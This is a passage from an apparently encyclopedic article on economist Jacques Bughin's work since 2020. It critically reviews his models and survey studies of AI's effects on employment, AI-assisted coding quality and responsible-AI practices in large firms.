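In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5. Another 10 percent scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected a financial result from it. The combined share had been 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the 2025 total.

An S-curve that starts at 3 percent in 2017 and reaches MGI's 35 percent in 2030 would pass through about 15 percent in 2025, not far above the 11 percent. But MGI's projection was for companies in general, and the companies behind the 11 percent are some of the largest in the world, with more money and expertise than most. Full absorption among ordinary companies is probably well behind the projected path, although the rapid rise since 2022 means it could still catch up.

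Yu and colleagues also compared the scores with the companies' financial results. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling at first as companies took up AI and rising among those that had embedded it deeply. This resembles MGI's account of front-runners, whose cash flow dips before it grows, though Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the pattern. They found no link between AI use and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. MGI's 16 percent depends on AI raising workers' output, an effect that had not appeared in these companies by 2025.

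## University and advisory work since 2020, and research on AI and jobs

Bughin left McKinsey in 2020 and that year became professor of management practice at ULB's Solvay Brussels School. He had been a fellow of two ULB research centres, ECARES and iCite, since 2012, according to Management & Data Science. The journal also lists a fellowship in applied economics at KU Leuven.

He took on most of his business roles in the same year. He founded MachaonAdvisory, a consultancy whose clients include the EU, the United Nations and private companies. He also became a venture partner at Antler, which backs start-ups, and a senior adviser to Fortino Capital, which invests in software companies in Western Europe. He joined the boards of Marquard Media and the property company Equilis, and the advisory board of STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel. In 2021 he became a senior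 adviser to Accenture Research, part of a consultancy that competes with McKinsey.

Management & Data Science also dates his role at the Portulans Institute to 2021, but the author's note in his article *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (Network Readiness Index, 2023) lists him on the institute's advisory board since 2019. He may have held two different roles there.

It is unclear which of these posts he still held in 2026. The author's note from November 2023 lists him as chief executive of MachaonAdvisory and a professor of management. An undated biographical note also lists MachaonAdvisory as his current post, but says that he "has been" a professor and is "now" a senior adviser to Fortino and Antler. This wording suggests, but does not confirm, that the professorship had ended. He was still publishing with van Zeebroeck of ULB in 2025, but he could have done so without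 a post there.

### From Covid-19 to generative AI

EconPapers lists 33 papers that Bughin wrote or co-wrote between 2020 and 2024 in *Working Papers TIMES²*, the series of iCite, now called Times². About a dozen were on Covid-19, including studies of telework and people's willingness to be vaccinated. AI became his main subject in 2023. EconPapers lists nothing by him in the series after 2024.

Some of these working papers are magazine articles. *How productive is GENERATIVE AI really?* (Bughin, 2023), for example, is a reprint from *The European Business Review*. In *Does Generative AI generate jobs?* (2023), Bughin wrote that workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI "might be largely unfounded". He argued this much more fully in a journal article that November.

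### The game between firms and workers

AI can lower a firm's employment by reducing the labour needed for each unit of output, but it can also raise employment by helping the firm sell more. If AI cuts the labour per unit by 20 percent, the firm must sell 25 percent more to keep all its workers (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

In *Does artificial intelligence kill employment growth* (2023), Bughin modelled a game between competing firms to find out when the second effect outweighs the first. Each firm first decides how much to invest in AI and how to divide the money between automation and innovation. The firms then choose how much to produce, as in the Cournot competition of his 1995 paper. Each firm also agrees with its workers on a base wage and a share of the profit. Bughin solved the game backwards, working out production and pay first and then the investment that a firm expecting those results would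 choose.

Automation and innovation differ in how easily rivals can copy them. Any firm can automate, so automation gives no lasting advantage. An innovation can give a firm exclusive rights and so a larger share of the market. In the model, a firm competing with n − 1 equal rivals has an expected market share of:

(1 + v(n − 1)) / n

Here v is the probability that the firm wins the exclusive innovation. In a market of four firms, each starts with a 25 percent share. A firm with a 20 percent chance of winning can expect a 40 percent share, and a firm certain to win takes the whole market.

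Profit-sharing lowers the base wage, and so the cost of producing more. This gives the firm the same advantage over rivals that Bughin's 1995 paper attributed to bargaining with a union. He again used the generalised Nash solution to divide the surplus. He also found that profit-sharing makes a firm invest more in innovation relative to automation, because the firm earns a larger margin on any sales it takes from rivals.

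Bughin's model sets the wage that workers can expect elsewhere at α times their current wage, where α is also the share of tasks that AI performs. This assumption is hard to defend because it implies that workers' prospects outside the firm improve as AI takes over more tasks, when one would expect them to get worse. Together with the bargaining equations, it gives α = 1 − φ, where φ is the workers' share of the profit. Workers who receive 40 percent of the profit would therefore always perform 40 percent of the tasks. The model's conclusion that workers with more bargaining power face less automation depends on this equation.

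According to the article's abstract, the theory predicts that AI's effect on employment "is not negative". The equations support the weaker claim that employment rises only if some combination of productive AI, successful innovation and price-sensitive customers increases sales enough to make up for the work that AI automates.

### What executives expected in 2017

Bughin tested the theory on McKinsey's 2017 survey of 3,000 firms. In March and April, the market research company TNS contacted a panel of 12,000 firms, and 25.6 percent gave usable answers. The respondents were board-level executives or heads of technology, and 19 percent were chief executives. TNS asked whether they expected using AI to change the number of jobs at their firm over the next three years.

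Bughin describes the firms as large, with an average of about 1,500 workers. But his size categories start at ten employees or fewer, and according to MGI more than a quarter of the sample was that small. His figures for AI use are also hard to reconcile with MGI's. In his table, 34 percent of firms had adopted robotics for many purposes, while MGI reported that 20 percent made serious use of any type of AI. The two may have used different definitions, but Bughin does not explain the gap.

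In all fourteen industries, most executives expected no change in total employment, but more expected a fall than a rise. Averaged across industries, about 20 percent expected fewer jobs and 10 percent more. The two groups were closest in high technology (19 and 17 percent) and telecoms (24 and 19 percent), which were among the most advanced users of AI.

The executives also gave their reasons for adopting AI. Bughin writes that gaining market share was as important as making the workforce more efficient. But in his table, workforce efficiency was the more common reason in eight industries and market share in two, and they were equally common in four.

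### The estimates

Bughin used an ordered probit model, which gives each firm a score and uses cut-off points to divide firms into those expecting fewer jobs, no change or more jobs. In simplified form:

score = b₀ + b₁ × AI types adopted + b₂ × commercial use + b₃ × aims + b₄ × profit margin + other factors

The other factors are the firm's country, industry and size, along with chance. Bughin uses "AI posture" to mean the firm's strategic stance, which here covers how far the firm has gone in using AI and whether it leans towards innovation or automation. His basic estimates were as follows.

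| Factor | Effect on the chance of expecting more jobs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adopting all five types of AI, compared with none | +5.2 |
| Using all five commercially, compared with only testing | +6.5 |
| Aiming to gain market share | +4.9 |
| Aiming to expand the market | +3.0 (not statistically significant) |
| Aiming to automate labour | −2.5 |
| Constant (the trend before these factors) | −15.1 |

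Full adoption and commercial use together add 11.7 points, not enough to offset the negative trend of 15.1. Adding the aim of gaining market share brings the total to +1.5. Bughin concludes that AI directed at product innovation can reverse the negative trend. But the constant alone has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true total could be a small loss.

Few firms were near full use in 2017. The average firm had adopted a third of the AI types and scored 16 percent for commercial use. By the estimates in the table, that level of use adds less than 3 points. Bughin also calls the average effect in 2017 minimal, but he argues that it has grown because AI use has nearly tripled since then.

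In a second version, he allowed the factors to strengthen or weaken each other. The effect of aiming for market share rose to about 8 points, and the effect of aiming to automate labour moved from −2.5 to −3.1 points. Firms that combined wide commercial use of AI with a push for market share were the most likely to expect more jobs.

Bughin then compares a firm with no AI, which has a 6 percent probability of losing jobs, with one that uses AI fully for commercial products, which has a 16 percent probability of gaining them. He adds these figures and reports a difference of 22 percent, but the sum has no clear meaning because they are probabilities of different outcomes.

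He also compares the 6 percent with other economists' estimates of the share of existing jobs that automation could eliminate. This is a mistake, because his figure is the chance that a firm expects any job losses. If 100 firms employ 1,000 people each and six of them cut ten jobs each, 6 percent of the firms have lost jobs, but only 0.06 percent of the jobs have gone. Bughin acknowledges elsewhere in the article that the survey cannot show how many jobs firms would gain or lose.

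### Cause and effect

The survey question was specifically about job changes caused by AI, which is better than comparing AI use with general hiring plans. But executives gave their opinions of AI's effect on jobs, not measurements of it. The three years the question covered had ended by the time Bughin published the results, but he could not check the forecasts against actual employment because the firms were anonymous.

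A growing firm may also be more likely to buy AI, pursue market share and expect to hire. To deal with part of this problem, Bughin used instruments, which are factors that should affect a firm's employment only through its use of AI. He used AI adoption outside the firm's industry and the firm's earlier investment in cloud computing and big data. The effects of adoption and commercial use remained positive.

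The second instrument is doubtful because firms that invested early in cloud computing may be richer or better managed than others, and so more likely to hire with or without AI. The instruments also apply only to how much AI a firm uses, so they can't show that a firm's aims affect its employment, which is the more original part of Bughin's argument. An executive who says the aim is to save labour will naturally expect fewer jobs, so that result is weak evidence of such an effect.

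The survey did not test the role of workers either, since no variable in the regression measures profit-sharing or bargaining power. Bughin still recommends that firms consider profit-sharing and job guarantees, but that advice comes from the model alone.

The most serious problem in drawing conclusions about total employment is that these firms' gains come partly from rivals, as do those of the front-runners in the 2018 simulation. If one firm uses AI to take customers from another and hires 50 people, its competitor may have to dismiss 50 or more. Bughin found a larger effect for firms seeking market share than for those seeking to expand the market, which makes this problem worse. His results could explain why some firms grow after adopting AI even if total employment falls.

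Bughin's lesson for managers avoids this problem. He argues that a firm puts its workers' jobs at risk if it falls behind its rivals in AI. This is plausible for a single firm, but it does not follow that workers as a whole are safer if every firm adopts AI faster.

He declared no commercial or financial relationships that could be seen as a conflict of interest, but the article lists email addresses for him at Fortino Capital and MachaonAdvisory. It also recommends that companies start using AI early, which could benefit both a technology investor and a consultancy. The data came from a survey for his former employer, as he states in the article. These ties do not make the results wrong, but a fuller declaration would have mentioned them.

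### Evidence on actual jobs

Some of the studies Bughin cites used records of actual jobs. He reports that Babina and colleagues found that jobs associated with AI product innovation grew by about 3 percent a year, and that studies of firms with AI patents found increases of 4 to 8 percent. These results support his view that innovation can create jobs at the firms that succeed in it. But he notes that patent studies leave out the much larger number of firms that use AI without inventing it.

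In McKinsey's recent surveys, far more executives expected job cuts than later reported them, which suggests that executives tend to overestimate them. If they did so in 2017, Bughin's negative trend was too pessimistic. The small employment effects in the central banks' survey also suggest that it was.

This evidence fits Bughin's claim that AI has not stopped employment from growing. It does not show that the effect on employment depends on a firm's AI posture, because the results do not separate firms that use AI to innovate from those that use it to save labour. A small average effect could also hide large losses in particular occupations or among younger workers. The systems firms use now can do far more than those of 2017, so small effects so far are weak evidence about the next few years.

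### Speed and quality in AI-assisted coding

Bughin's argument about jobs depends on firms turning AI into products that people will buy. In *The Role of Firm AI Capabilities in Generative AI-pair Coding*, Bughin (2024) examined one part of that process, software developers' use of generative AI to help write code, at firms in several countries. Firms with larger gains in speed tended to have lower-quality code. After he adjusted for quality, the gains depended on whether a firm had also invested in data, training and AI governance.

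The adjustment can make a large difference. If a team writes 100 units of code and 10 percent is faulty, it has 90 usable units. With AI, it might write 130 units with 20 percent faulty, which leaves 104 usable units. Its total output has risen by 30 percent, but its usable output has risen by only about 16 percent.

Mert Demirer of MIT, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang later found a similar gap in data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. According to MIT Sloan, AI tools substantially increased the amount of code developers wrote but had a smaller effect on the software they released. The researchers tracked work through several stages, including review and release, so their study can show where the gains shrink. Bughin's correlation cannot show whether speed lowers quality or whether firms with weaker quality control work faster. But both studies suggest that the amount of code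 written is a poor measure of how much AI helps a firm.

### Responsible AI in large firms

Bughin's other main subject in this period was responsible AI, meaning the rules and practices that firms use to keep AI fair, safe and accountable. In 2023 he worked with an unnamed consultancy on a survey of more than 1,500 large companies in ten countries. In his article for the Network Readiness Index, he reported that about 80 percent had begun some form of responsible AI. On average they used four of the ten practices in the survey, and only 2 percent used all ten. European companies were behind those in India and Japan, and high-tech companies were not ahead of those in other industries.

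*Doing versus Saying* (Bughin, 2024), published in *AI & Society* in 2025, examines "decoupling", in which a company announces rules for responsible AI but does not apply them in its daily work. Bughin found that social pressure was associated with designing responsible AI policies but not with carrying them out, while competitive pressure was associated with carrying them out but not with designing them. Companies with better data, technical systems and staff skills were more likely to do both.

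The finding on social pressure is plausible, because outsiders can see a published policy much more easily than they can check whether staff follow it. This suggests that public criticism will achieve more if companies have to show evidence of what they do. But companies rated their own progress in the 2023 survey, and if the later paper relies on the same kind of answers, some of what it counts as "doing" may only be what companies say they do.

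The effect of competition is harder to explain. In the 2023 survey, Bughin found no visible link between responsible AI and the financial return on AI, so companies had no obvious profit to gain from it. They may have been imitating each other. About 30 percent of the companies called responsible AI a top priority, and Bughin writes that many of them wanted mainly to catch up with their peers.
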